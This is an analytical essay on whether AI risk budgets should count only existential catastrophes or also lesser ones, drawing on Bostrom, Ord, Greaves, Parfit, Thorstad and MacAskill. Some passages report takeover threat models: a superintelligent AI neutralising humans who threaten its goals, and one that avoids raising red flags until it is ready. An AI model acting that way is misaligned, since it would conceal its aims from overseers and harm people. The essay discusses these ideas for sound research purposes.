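# Existential-Only Accounting and the Weight of Lesser AI Catastrophes

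## What counts as an existential catastrophe, and what a risk budget is

An AI risk budget is the total probability of AI-caused failure that a society, or a company developing AI, agrees to tolerate over a stated period. Anyone who sets one has to decide which failures count and then pick a number. Some people count only existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. This approach is called existential-only accounting. Others would also count sub-existential catastrophes, which kill very many people or wreck major systems but leave humanity able, at least in principle, to recover.

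Suppose somebody uses an AI system to design a pathogen, and the resulting pandemic kills 80 million people, about 1% of everyone alive. Hospitals fail in many countries and economies shrink, but most of the world is working again within some years. Now suppose instead that a developer loses control of its AI systems, and human civilisation ends and never recovers. Should both catastrophes count against the same risk budget, the number that limits how fast anyone builds advanced AI, and if so, how heavily should each count? Somebody who thinks the budget should cover only the second may still want strict laws and strong pandemic defences to prevent the first.

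### Extinction and the loss of potential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk, which he defined as a risk that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. The philosopher Toby Ord shortens this to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves (2023) surveys the rival definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* and treats these two as essentially equivalent. Ord doesn't mention extinction because it already destroys that potential, and he uses "humanity" as shorthand for intelligent life that began on Earth.

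Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) sorts existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation is intact but has little or no value. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) gives an example that shows why the definition has to include dystopia. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and everybody dies. The eruption causes the extinction, but most of the damage happened at the takeover, which is what people should have tried to prevent.

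Extinction is not always an existential catastrophe either. Greaves points out that humanity will eventually go extinct whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, and that an extinction that late is not a catastrophe in any sense that bears on decisions. She also sees no loss in *Homo sapiens* disappearing if our descendants evolve into another species, or if a successor with the same intelligence and capacity for feeling replaces us. She even allows that a takeover by AI systems without feelings, in which every human dies, need not be an existential catastrophe if the AI goes on to create large numbers of beings who live well. This depends on an impartial standpoint with no special concern for humans, and many people would reject that standpoint before accepting her conclusion.

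Greaves notes that philosophers dispute whether premature extinction would be enormously bad. If the goodness of a world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives, extinction is a vast loss because it prevents all future generations from existing. The implication is less clear on "person-affecting" views, which (roughly) count an outcome as worse only if it is worse for somebody. Views that give strong priority to reducing suffering may not count extinction as bad. For simplicity, Greaves assumes that extinction is enormously bad and uses it as the benchmark. Anyone who rejects this assumption needs a different benchmark and will get different answers when comparing a pandemic with it.

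### From potential to expected value

The word "potential" is hard to apply when recovery is unlikely but possible. Cotton-Barratt and Ord change their example so that humanity has a slight chance of escaping the regime. It seems wrong to say the takeover no longer counts as an existential catastrophe, since people have the same reasons to avoid this regime as an inescapable one. But if it does count and humanity then escapes, the "permanent" destruction of potential was not permanent.

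Greaves considers several readings of "potential." If it means the value of the best future that remains possible, it hardly ever falls, because almost nothing becomes strictly impossible. For example, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown leaves the best possible future unchanged. If potential means how well things would go provided humanity acted as well as it could, the definition of existential catastrophe excludes the cases that worry people, such as entrenched dictatorships, where nobody expects humanity to act well. The reading she thinks workable defines potential as expected value.

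Expected value is a probability-weighted average: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. A 2% chance of a pandemic that kills 80 million people has an expected toll of 1.6 million deaths, although no such pandemic would actually kill 1.6 million. Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Greaves writes a version of this as an inequality, on which an event *C* is an existential catastrophe if

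$$E[V,p] - E[V,p_C] > \alpha\,(E[V,p] - E[V,p_X])$$

*V* is the value of how things turn out over the whole future, and *p* stands for the current probabilities. The probabilities on the supposition that *C* happens are *p_C*, and those on the supposition that humanity goes extinct at once and painlessly are *p_X*. The left side is the value lost if *C* happens, and the bracket on the right is all the value there is to lose. Alpha is the "large fraction". Greaves suggests that either 90% or 50% would be reasonable, and she accepts this vagueness because the concept is vague in the same way.

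We can use invented numbers to illustrate how this applies to a global collapse. Suppose today's prospects are worth 100 and immediate extinction is worth 0. Suppose also, crudely, that a civilisation regains the full 100 if it recovers and gets 0 if it never does.

- If the survivors have a 70% chance of recovery, the collapse costs 30. It is sub-existential on either threshold.
- If they have a 30% chance, it costs 70, which makes it existential when alpha is 50% and sub-existential when alpha is 90%.
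- If they have a 5% chance, it costs 95. It is existential on both thresholds, although billions of people may still be alive and might yet rebuild.

Two people who disagree about whether such a collapse should count against an existential-only budget may therefore disagree about alpha or about the chance of recovery. Alpha is a choice about where to draw a line, so no evidence will settle it. The chance of recovery is a question of fact, though a very hard one. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied the matter for the Forethought Foundation, splits the factual question further. She estimates how likely a collapse is to lead fairly directly to extinction, and treats the chance of indefinite technological stagnation as a separate problem. Recovery also needs a definition. A common one is regaining a technological level comparable to the one lost, but authors differ, and a looser definition gives a higher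 chance.

Defining existential catastrophe by lost expected value has some odd consequences. If the survivors of a collapse have a 5% chance of rebuilding and they succeed, the collapse was still an existential catastrophe, because expected value fell when it happened. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call the lucky rebound an "existential eucatastrophe", an event after which there is much more expected value than before. If a regime takes over and later closes off the last hope of escape, they count two existential catastrophes. Greaves also considers a definition based on how things actually turn out, which avoids this double counting. But then nobody living through a collapse could be sure whether it was existential, and people who set a risk budget have to decide that beforehand.

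They also have to specify which probabilities to use. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use objective ones. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, those that the available evidence supports, and adds that the supposition in her formula must be about what an event *causes*. If a dictatorship secretly made itself permanent and the public later found out, the discovery would be terrible news, but the takeover would be the catastrophe. Similarly, a study showing that survivors of a collapse could never rebuild would not itself be a catastrophe, though it would change the collapse's classification from sub-existential to existential.

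Greaves's preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent, because she wants to exclude an enormous but brief burst of suffering after which things return to normal. Likewise, a disaster is not existential under this definition, however many people it kills, unless it also worsens the prospects of everyone who comes after.

### A ladder of severity

The categories form a rough ladder.

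| Rung | What happens | An AI example | Existential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty event | Thousands to hundreds of millions die, and civilisation keeps working | A pandemic from an AI-designed pathogen kills 80 million people | No, unless it badly damages the survivors' long-run prospects |
| Civilisational collapse | Nearly all the world's critical systems (food, water, power, government) fail at once for more than six months | An AI-run cyberattack brings down power grids almost everywhere, and famine follows | Depends on the chance of recovery |
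| Extinction or permanent loss | Nobody survives, or the survivors have lost most of what the future was worth | Humans lose control of AI systems that then kill everyone; a dictatorship uses AI to make itself permanent | Yes |

A collapse can become an existential catastrophe long after it begins. In one of Greaves's examples, a nuclear war or pandemic reduces humanity to a small population living at subsistence level, and advanced technological civilisation never re-emerges. The loss becomes permanent only because civilisation fails to recover over the following centuries. A permanent dictatorship, on the other hand, could be an existential catastrophe without any collapse and with few deaths. Extreme climate change, another of her examples, could also qualify if it permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support, even if it didn't make extinction more likely.

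Usage is also loosest on the middle rung. *Civilizational collapse*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, counts any drastic fall in population, or in political, economic or social complexity, across essentially the whole world for an extended period. By that standard, a plague that killed half of humanity while governments and power stations kept running would be a collapse. It would not be one on the stricter test of failing systems, yet it is too deadly for the bottom rung as the table describes it, so it falls in a gap between the two rungs. Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that the various definitions agree most of the time on what is an existential risk. That is surely right for the ends of the ladder, where a case such as the death of every human being can be classified without a formal definition.

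### Spending a risk budget

In passages from his book collected in *What is existential security*, a post on the same forum, Ord calls for "a strict risk budget over our entire future", which each generation should use sparingly because nobody can replenish it. The budget has to cover all of time because a risk that is low in each century can still add up. If existential risk stayed at 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, only about 5% as long as it has lasted already. But if the risk fell by a tenth every century (1%, then 0.9%, then 0.81%), humanity would have a little over a 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. *What is existential security* adds that a constant risk can also stay within the budget if it is tiny enough, since a risk of one in 100 trillion per year over a trillion years totals around 1%.

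An AI risk budget is narrower, covering one source of danger over a limited number of years. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes how a single developer might run one. The developer accepts risk up to a fixed tolerance and divides that allowance among capabilities, so a company that wants better coding models might give a larger share to the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks. *CENTRY* (2026) similarly divides a total allowance within one AI system among datasets, hardware and models. In practice, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no company that expresses its risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability, even among those that, like OpenAI, had defined severe harm in terms of deaths and dollars.

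In an example that again uses invented figures, a government tolerates a 1% chance of AI-caused failure over ten years. Its advisers put the chance of an existential loss of control at 0.6% and the chance of the 80-million-death pandemic at 2%. The total is 0.6% if only existential risks count and about 2.6% if both count, since probabilities this small can be added without much error.

Under existential-only accounting, which fits Bostrom's Maxipok rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, the government has used 0.6% and has 0.4% left. If it counts the pandemic as though it were as bad as extinction, the total is 2.6%, well over the 1% budget. Most people would want something in between, which requires a severity weight, a number from 0 to 1 for how bad a catastrophe is as a fraction of extinction. With a weight *w* on the pandemic, the total is 0.6% plus 2% times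 *w*, which stays within budget as long as *w* is no more than 0.2.

If only the deaths of people now alive matter, the pandemic is about 1% as bad as extinction, so *w* is 0.01 and the charge is only 0.02%. If future generations matter too and the world fully recovers, *w* is smaller still, because extinction would prevent all of those future lives and the pandemic very few of them. On this view, a weight of 0.2 means that the pandemic destroys a fifth of the expected value of the future. Justifying a weight anywhere near that requires claiming that the pandemic does lasting damage beyond its death toll, for instance by wrecking institutions or making a later existential catastrophe more likely.

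Losing a fifth of the future's expected value would still fall well short of Greaves's lower threshold of 50%, so existential-only accounting would not count it. With alpha at 50%, an event that reduces that value by 49% uses none of the risk budget, while one that reduces it by 51% counts in full. The essay *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* raises roughly this objection, arguing that assumptions that began as rules of thumb became fixed in the field's terms, which now steer people away from expected-value analysis.

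## The argument for counting only existential failures

A government with a 1% risk budget could simplify its accounts by giving every catastrophe short of an existential one a severity weight of zero. Most supporters of this approach think that 80 million deaths matter, but that losing the entire future would be so much worse that the deaths hardly change the total. They often trace this idea to the British philosopher Derek Parfit.

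### Parfit's comparison and Bostrom's rule

At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost everyone agrees that peace is best and the war that kills everyone is worst. Parfit expected most people to say that the bigger gap is between peace and the 99% war, since it accounts for nearly all the deaths. He thought the gap between the two wars was very much bigger.

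With 8 billion people alive, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion. Killing everyone else adds only 80 million deaths, the same toll as the AI-designed pandemic in the earlier example. For Parfit those last 80 million deaths matter more than all the others, because they leave nobody to have children. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth could stay habitable for another billion years, so most of human history may still be ahead. If 1% of people survive, that history can still happen. This assumes that the survivors could rebuild civilisation, and probably would, as the philosopher David Thorstad says when he retells the comparison in *High Risk, Low Reward*, a blog post summarising his paper of the same name.

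In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom estimated that if people could one day settle the surrounding supercluster of galaxies, each second of delay loses at least 100 trillion potential human lives. He still concluded that a utilitarian should care far more about whether settlement happens than about when, because galaxies last for billions of years and nobody today could plausibly bring settlement forward by more than a few decades. By his estimate, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion years.

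Maxipok turns this into the practical rule of maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom calls it a rule of thumb and accepts that people have other moral aims. Used as an accounting rule, however, it would give no weight to a pandemic from which the world recovers, or to making an OK future better.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom conservatively estimates that extinction would destroy at least 10^16 future lives. Eighty million deaths are eight billionths of that number. A 2% chance of the pandemic would then add about 0.00000002% to the government's total, so leaving the pandemic out would make almost no difference.

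### Three premises

To get from Parfit's comparison to existential-only accounting, one has to accept that:

1. The future holds most of the value at stake.
2. Civilisation recovers from anything short of existential catastrophe.
3. Surviving futures do not differ much in value.

Nick Beckstead, writing in 2015 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes the view he is arguing against using only the first two conditions, which leaves a gap. Suppose a collapse kills billions and the survivors certainly rebuild, but their civilisation has harsher values and ends up 20% less valuable than ours would have been. They have recovered by any technological standard, yet the collapse still has a severity weight of 0.2, the most that the government's budget allowed for the pandemic. So the futures open to survivors also have to be worth about as much as ours. The next section examines whether surviving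 futures differ much in value.

The premise about recovery can sound true by definition, because an unrecoverable collapse already counts as existential. Beckstead avoids this by classifying events by death toll. A "level 1" event kills hundreds of millions of people, and a "level 2" event kills everyone. The definitions then leave open how often a level 1 event leads to a permanently worse future. Beckstead guesses that full recovery is significantly more likely than not, but he is far from sure. The evidence is in the sections on past collapses and on whether survivors of a modern catastrophe could rebuild.

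### Whether AI disasters are either contained or total

Beckstead's case for counting lesser disasters depends on how common they are. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions this century is 5% and the chance of one that kills everyone is 0.05%. If 1 in 100 of the lesser pandemics permanently wrecked the future, they would add another 0.05% chance of losing it, and a planner who counted only extinction would miss half the risk.

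If both chances are 5%, the lesser disasters still add 0.05%, but extinction contributes a hundred times as much, so ignoring the lesser disasters changes the total very little. Beckstead believed that extinction was much less likely than a lesser catastrophe for every global hazard he knew of, with the possible exception of advanced AI.

Beckstead quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argued that AI is more likely than other hazards to cause a full existential catastrophe "as opposed to a merely billions dead catastrophe". He reasoned that people are adaptable, and that enough of them could survive a nuclear war, a supervirus or a supervolcano in stocked bunkers for the species to continue. Unlike a virus, a superintelligent AI could seek out and neutralise any humans it recognised as a threat to its goals.

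If this is right, AI disasters tend to be either contained or total. A system too weak to defeat people does limited damage before they shut it down, and a system strong enough to defeat them leaves nobody able to rebuild. Existential-only accounting would then lose little, because few disasters would fall between these extremes.

The argument covers only one kind of AI disaster, though. If a terrorist uses an AI system to design a virus, the people in the bunkers are as safe from it as from any other virus. Beckstead himself thought, "most debatably", that deliberate misuse of advanced AI was arguably more likely than extinction by a powerful AI with the wrong values, but in his conclusion he says only that the two may be comparably likely.

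*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* urges Open Philanthropy to look into safeguards against AI-worsened nuclear war and engineered pandemics. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work.) It estimates a 26% chance of an AGI-related catastrophe, and splits that figure according to whether humans lose control of the AI and whether they can recover afterwards.

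| | Unrecoverable | Recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Humans lose control of the AI | 5.7% | 3.3% |
| They do not lose control | 6.0% | 10.9% |

These figures are rough judgements. They partly fit Muehlhauser's argument, since losing control makes a catastrophe much more likely to be unrecoverable. But in these estimates, over a third of loss-of-control catastrophes are still recoverable, as are more than half of AI catastrophes overall. These recoverable catastrophes fall in the middle ground that the "contained or total" claim treats as nearly empty.

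It is also unclear how sudden a total disaster would be. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in Noema, describes several checkpoints that a rogue AI would have to pass before it could cause human extinction, each of which could serve as a red flag. The essay treats extinction by AI as a hypothetical risk that would become pressing only when such flags appear. The checkpoints also count against the "contained or total" claim, because people who notice a red flag late might stop an AI system after it has killed millions. Muehlhauser could reply that a superintelligence would avoid raising red flags until it was ready. Much depends on how capable AI systems are when they first cause serious harm, which neither argument settles.

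### How much of the value lies in the future

The economist Andrew Leigh, a minister in the Australian government, argued in May 2026 that extinction differs from a large economic shock in kind as well as in size. His lecture, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026), expresses this with a standard formula for social welfare:

$$W = E\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,u(c_t)\,S_t\,dt$$

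Here *c* is consumption at time *t*, and *u* is the wellbeing people get from it. *S* equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction, *ρ* is the discount rate, which gives less weight to later wellbeing, and *E* denotes the expected value. In a recession or a war, *c* falls and later recovers, whereas extinction sets *S* to 0 permanently, so every later term is 0. Leigh allows that a catastrophe which permanently rules out recovery could belong in the same class as extinction.

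The formula shows why an economist might treat extinction and collapse differently, but it doesn't show that extinction is vastly worse. That depends on how much of *W* comes from the distant future, which in turn depends on the discount rate and on whether people who don't exist yet count at all.

On a strict person-affecting view, extinction is terrible only for the 8 billion people it kills, because nobody else exists for it to harm. Parfit's 99% war is then about 99% as bad as extinction, and the pandemic keeps a weight of 0.01. Leigh finds it hard to believe that further lives worth living have no moral value, and he points out that citizens talk about being good ancestors and parents dream about their great-great-grandchildren. This shows that people want humanity to continue, but it is weaker evidence for the total view, on which wellbeing adds up and 10^16 lives matter a million times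 more than 10^10.

Someone could also think extinction uniquely bad for reasons that have little to do with the number of future lives. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) lists several that philosophers have defended: our projects would stay unfinished, every culture and family would end, and there would be no more art or science. These reasons distinguish the 100% war from the 99% war, but it isn't obvious how they could justify a ratio of a hundred million to one. If the end of every culture were as bad as all the deaths put together, the pandemic's weight would fall only from 0.01 to 0.005.

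Leigh also reports work by the economist Charles Jones on how much a society should spend to reduce existential risk from AI, even if it places no value on future generations. Some versions of Jones's model justify spending 1% of GDP a year, and his baseline selfish version justifies more than 8%. So one can support heavy spending on AI safety without assuming anything about the far future. But if only people now alive count, a disaster that kills a tenth of them is roughly a tenth as bad as extinction, so this argument can't justify leaving that disaster out of the budget.

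Discounting has a similar effect. Economists often discount future income at 3% to 5% a year. If wellbeing stayed constant forever and a government discounted it at 3%, about 95% of its total value would fall within the next hundred years. A collapse that wiped out that century's wellbeing and then reversed completely would have a weight of about 0.95. Leigh thinks such rates are a poor fit for questions of human survival, because a 5% rate would make Christopher Columbus worth more than all 8 billion people alive today.

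People who agree with him usually still accept one reason for discounting, the possibility that nobody will be around. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) presents an economic model in which this possibility always makes people more impatient. Having children can offset at least part of the impatience that comes from one's own mortality, but extinction would kill the children too.

### Thorstad's objection

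Thorstad uses that same possibility to argue against the astronomical value of preventing extinction. He grants his opponents the total view and the use of expected value, and he applies no discount for time. He starts from a model that Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski had worked on before him, as Thorstad (2022) acknowledges in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier version of the paper. It assumes that each century of human existence has the same value *v*, that the risk of extinction is the same *r* in every century, and that nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is then

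$$v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

because humanity has to survive *i* centuries in a row to enjoy the *i*th. Thorstad takes 20% per century as a pessimistic view of the risk, which is close to what some experts say. Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe by 2100 is one in six, and participants at an Oxford conference in 2008 gave a median of 19% for extinction. At 20% the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

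Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by two percentage points. Survival is worth five centuries on average, this one and the four that follow, so the cut is worth 2% of five, or 0.1 centuries. If the risk had started at 2%, a cut of a tenth would raise the chance of survival by only 0.2 points, but survival would be worth 50 centuries, so the cut would still be worth 0.1 centuries. In general, cutting the risk by a fraction *f* is worth *fv*, whatever the initial risk, where *v* is the value of one century. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one century, which is a great deal but far less than 10^16 lives.

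Thorstad then makes the model more favorable to reducing existential risk by assuming that later centuries might be worth more than this one, because more people will live longer and better lives. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, as a multiple of the present century's value.

| Extinction risk per century | Every century worth the same | The *n*th century worth *n* times as much | The *n*th century worth *n*² times as much |
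|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 5 | 495 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 50 | 49,950 |
| 0.02% | 0.1 | 500 | about 5 million |

Huge values appear only where the starting risk is low. People who think the world is very dangerous get small values even if they assume fast growth. Assuming that an action today reduces the risk in every future century does not raise these values much. With a starting risk of 20% and no growth, permanently cutting the risk by a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century, and cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries.

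Thorstad's models leave out catastrophes short of extinction, but they are easy to add. If humanity took three centuries to recover from a collapse, and we make the harsh assumption that those centuries would be worth nothing, the collapse would destroy about 0.3% of the future's expected value at an extinction risk of 0.1% per century. At a 20% risk it would destroy 49%, because the expected future is much shorter. So the more dangerous one thinks the world is, the smaller Parfit's gap becomes between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. The 80-million-death pandemic still gets little weight. If it destroys 1% of this century's value, its weight at a 20% risk is about 0.002, lower than the 0.01 it gets from counting deaths alone.

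### The time of perils

The usual reply is that the risk won't stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined planetary civilisations that gain the power to destroy themselves and then either learn to limit it or perish. He called this period the "time of perils". If humanity is in one now, surviving the next few centuries could lead to an extremely long and safe future.

Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century ever after. Under Thorstad's formula for the time of perils, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 160 centuries, compared with 0.1 in the simple model. This large value requires both a short dangerous period and a very low risk afterward. If the later risk is 1% instead of 0.01%, the same cut is worth 1.6 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries instead of two, the cut is worth about 3, because humanity will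 probably not survive to reach the safe period.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far and so soon. One popular reason to expect such a fall is that people will settle other planets. According to an EA Forum summary of his paper, Thorstad argues that settlement reduces some dangers but is unlikely to help against the most worrying ones, such as bioterrorism and misaligned AI.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on the same forum, gives a better reason, based on how AI risk differs from other risks. Asteroids and nuclear weapons threaten humanity for as long as they exist, so the cumulative chance of disaster grows over time. Developing superintelligent AI may be a danger humanity faces only once. If such AI is impossible, or if humanity survives its arrival, the danger may be over. A benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over its rivals might even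 suppress the other risks.

The reply also argues that even a modest credence in a safe future can make the expected future very large. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% annual chance of extinction, which gives humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought Stern's figure was at least ten times too high, and at 0.01% the chance of lasting that long is about 37%. Somebody who finds the two estimates equally credible should average the chances of survival, which gives roughly 18%, almost all of it from the lower estimate of the risk. The reply suggests a credence of 5% or 10% that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a commenter asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the answer was "just my subjective judgement".

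The reply is more convincing about the size of the future. The expected future shrinks to a few centuries only if we are very confident that the risk will stay high forever, and it is hard to see what could justify that confidence. But most of the future's expected value then comes from scenarios in which things go unusually well. Leigh notes that unaligned AI is the largest danger in Ord's estimates, and if the reply is right, AI is also one of the more likely ways out of danger.

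### How people answer Parfit's question

Parfit only guessed that most people would disagree with him, and Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced his nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the death toll in the non-extinction case from 99% to 80%, which made recovery more believable. Participants first ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, 80% deaths and 100% deaths. Large majorities ranked them in that order, from best to worst, and were then asked whether the difference between the first two or the last two was greater. The researchers counted those who chose the last two as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

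In the main British sample of 1,251 people, only 50 of the 213 who reached that question in the plain version chose it, or 23%. The other participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made 80% or 100% of people sterile and killed nobody. In a third, participants read a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, including the chance of recovery after the 80% catastrophe. In a "utopia" version, they read that humanity, unless it went extinct, would live for a very long time in a world better in every way, after a recovery period if needed. The researchers repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans, and the plain and utopia versions with 196 Oxford students.

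| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not run |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not run |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | not run |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect what comes later. The zebra and sterilisation results fit this, since both versions make the deaths less vivid or remove them. However, the sterilisation effect in the American sample narrowly missed statistical significance. In both public samples, people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

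For risk budgets, it matters that participants in the utopia version are told all three premises: that the future will be long and wonderful, that humanity will recover from the lesser catastrophe, and that the recovered world will be as good as one that never suffered it. Most then agree with Parfit, but between a quarter and a third still don't. Without those assurances, most people disagree with him. Some of these people may have neglected the future, as the researchers suggest, while others may have thought about it and doubted that it would be so good. In a separate American sample of 183, the average participant expected the future to be about as good as the present.

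Schubert and colleagues also put the question to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of those who reached the second question, 86% found extinction uniquely bad in the plain version and 95% did in the utopia version. These groups were small and recruited largely through effective altruism channels, so they were more likely to include people who find Parfit convincing.

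The team that ran the main experiment also ran both replications. The closest later study, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), has one author from that team and did not rerun Parfit's comparison. Between 66% and 70% of participants in its American and Chinese samples said extinction within a century would be bad, and most of the rest said it would be neither good nor bad. The median American said the chance of extinction this century would have to be 30% for it to deserve the very highest priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%.

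In a further experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. This lowered the median probability they required for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, presumably because the comparison made the larger stakes easier to see. But when dividing limited resources between preventing extinction and problems such as healthcare and education, they gave extinction no more priority than the control group did. Coleman and colleagues say future work should compare extinction with catastrophes that people survive. A government would need that comparison for its severity weights to reflect public opinion.

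## Whether surviving futures differ much in value

Existential-only accounting assumes that all futures in which humanity avoids existential catastrophe are worth about the same. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, objected that Bostrom's argument doesn't establish this. He agreed that protecting humanity's long-term potential is extremely important, but thought a much broader class of actions could affect it and found no reason in the argument to single out existential risk. The other effects are now called trajectory changes, meaning lasting changes in how good the future is that don't come from preventing an existential catastrophe.

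Bostrom replied that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones, and less useful if many futures are about equally plausible and their value varies continuously. The most detailed argument that value does vary continuously is *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by the philosopher Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi. They argue that even people who think the long-term future matters most should reject Maxipok.

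### Existential impact and trajectory impact

MacAskill and Assadi compare an action *x* with a baseline *b*, in which somebody simply wastes the time or money they control. *P* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and *K* is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. If the future after an existential catastrophe is worth nothing, the action's overall impact is

$$\Delta EV_x = (P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b)$$

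The part with the two *P*s in brackets is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The part with the two *K*s in brackets is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe.

Their main example is a choice about world government. Advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone, and the chance of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would cut that to zero, but it would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If the future without the government is worth 1 when humanity survives, the existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The world government makes things worse by 0.04, yet it is the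 better choice under Maxipok. It would make things worse overall with any lasting loss above 1%.

We can apply the same formula to a disaster by substituting the disaster for the action. Suppose an attack with an AI-designed pathogen causes the 80-million-death pandemic, and frightened governments respond by placing everyone under permanent AI surveillance. The deaths hardly affect either term if the population recovers. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe with or without the surveillance. If the surveillance makes the future 5% less valuable, the trajectory impact is 0.9 × −0.05 = −0.045, which is as bad as 4.5 extra percentage points of existential risk.

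A lasting loss of about 1.1% would be as bad as one percentage point of existential risk, because 0.9 × 0.011 is about 0.01. This assumes that the surveillance is certain to last forever. If it might not, the loss has to be larger to have the same expected cost:

| Chance that the attack leads to permanent surveillance | Loss of future value that equals one percentage point of existential risk |
|---|---|
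| 100% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 2% | 56% |

Surveillance might also stop later terrorists. If it cut existential risk by one percentage point, the whole episode, including the 80 million deaths, would count as an improvement under existential-only accounting.

### Two clusters of futures

MacAskill and Assadi call the assumption behind Maxipok "Dichotomy": the difference humanity and its successors make to the value of the universe is "very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take". Possible futures form one cluster worth close to nothing and another worth a great deal, with very few in between. If moving a future within its cluster changes little, and people can affect which cluster it lands in, then nearly all the value of a good action comes from its existential impact. The world government could not then reduce the future's value by 5%. It would either keep the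 future in the good cluster, with almost no loss, or move it into the bad one, which would be an existential catastrophe.

There are three arguments for Dichotomy, though it looks implausible at first because a dictator with permanent control of the world could presumably make it wonderful, terrible or anything in between. Each argument, if correct, would give a different reason why what happens in the surveillance example would not harm the long-run future.

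### Convergence on good societies

Bostrom suggested to Beckstead that "many sufficiently good future civilizations would over time asymptote to the optimal track", meaning that they would get ever closer to the best possible path. MacAskill and Assadi take him to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1% of possible value would go on to achieve 90% of it. On this view, the surveillance states would eventually reform, and their time in power would barely reduce the future's value.

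They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care. He might also avoid moral arguments so that they couldn't change his mind. Cultural evolution wouldn't force him to improve either, since he would have no competitors. Even without a dictator, people could misunderstand morality, act in their own interest or be constrained by earlier decisions.

A more careful argument for convergence relies on people becoming extremely rich. Suppose their preferences have the form

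$$U = f(x) + g(y)$$

where *x* is what they spend on themselves and *y* is what they spend on moral aims. Each extra unit of *x* gives less satisfaction than the one before, while each extra unit of *y* gives about the same. As an invented example, let *f* be the natural logarithm of *x* and let *g* be 0.001 times *y*. Such a person spends their first 1,000 units on themselves, because until then another unit of comfort satisfies them more than another unit of doing good. After that, every further unit goes to moral aims. With 10,000 units they spend 90% on moral aims, and with a million they spend 99.9%. So even people who care only slightly about morality would eventually spend nearly everything on it.

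MacAskill and Assadi point out that some selfish desires don't fade either. Someone might want to live as long as possible or collect star systems. People who each want to be the richest could also compete without limit, although the desire would fade for whoever won. The moral aims might also be wrong, so that most of the universe's resources go into building temples to a particular god.

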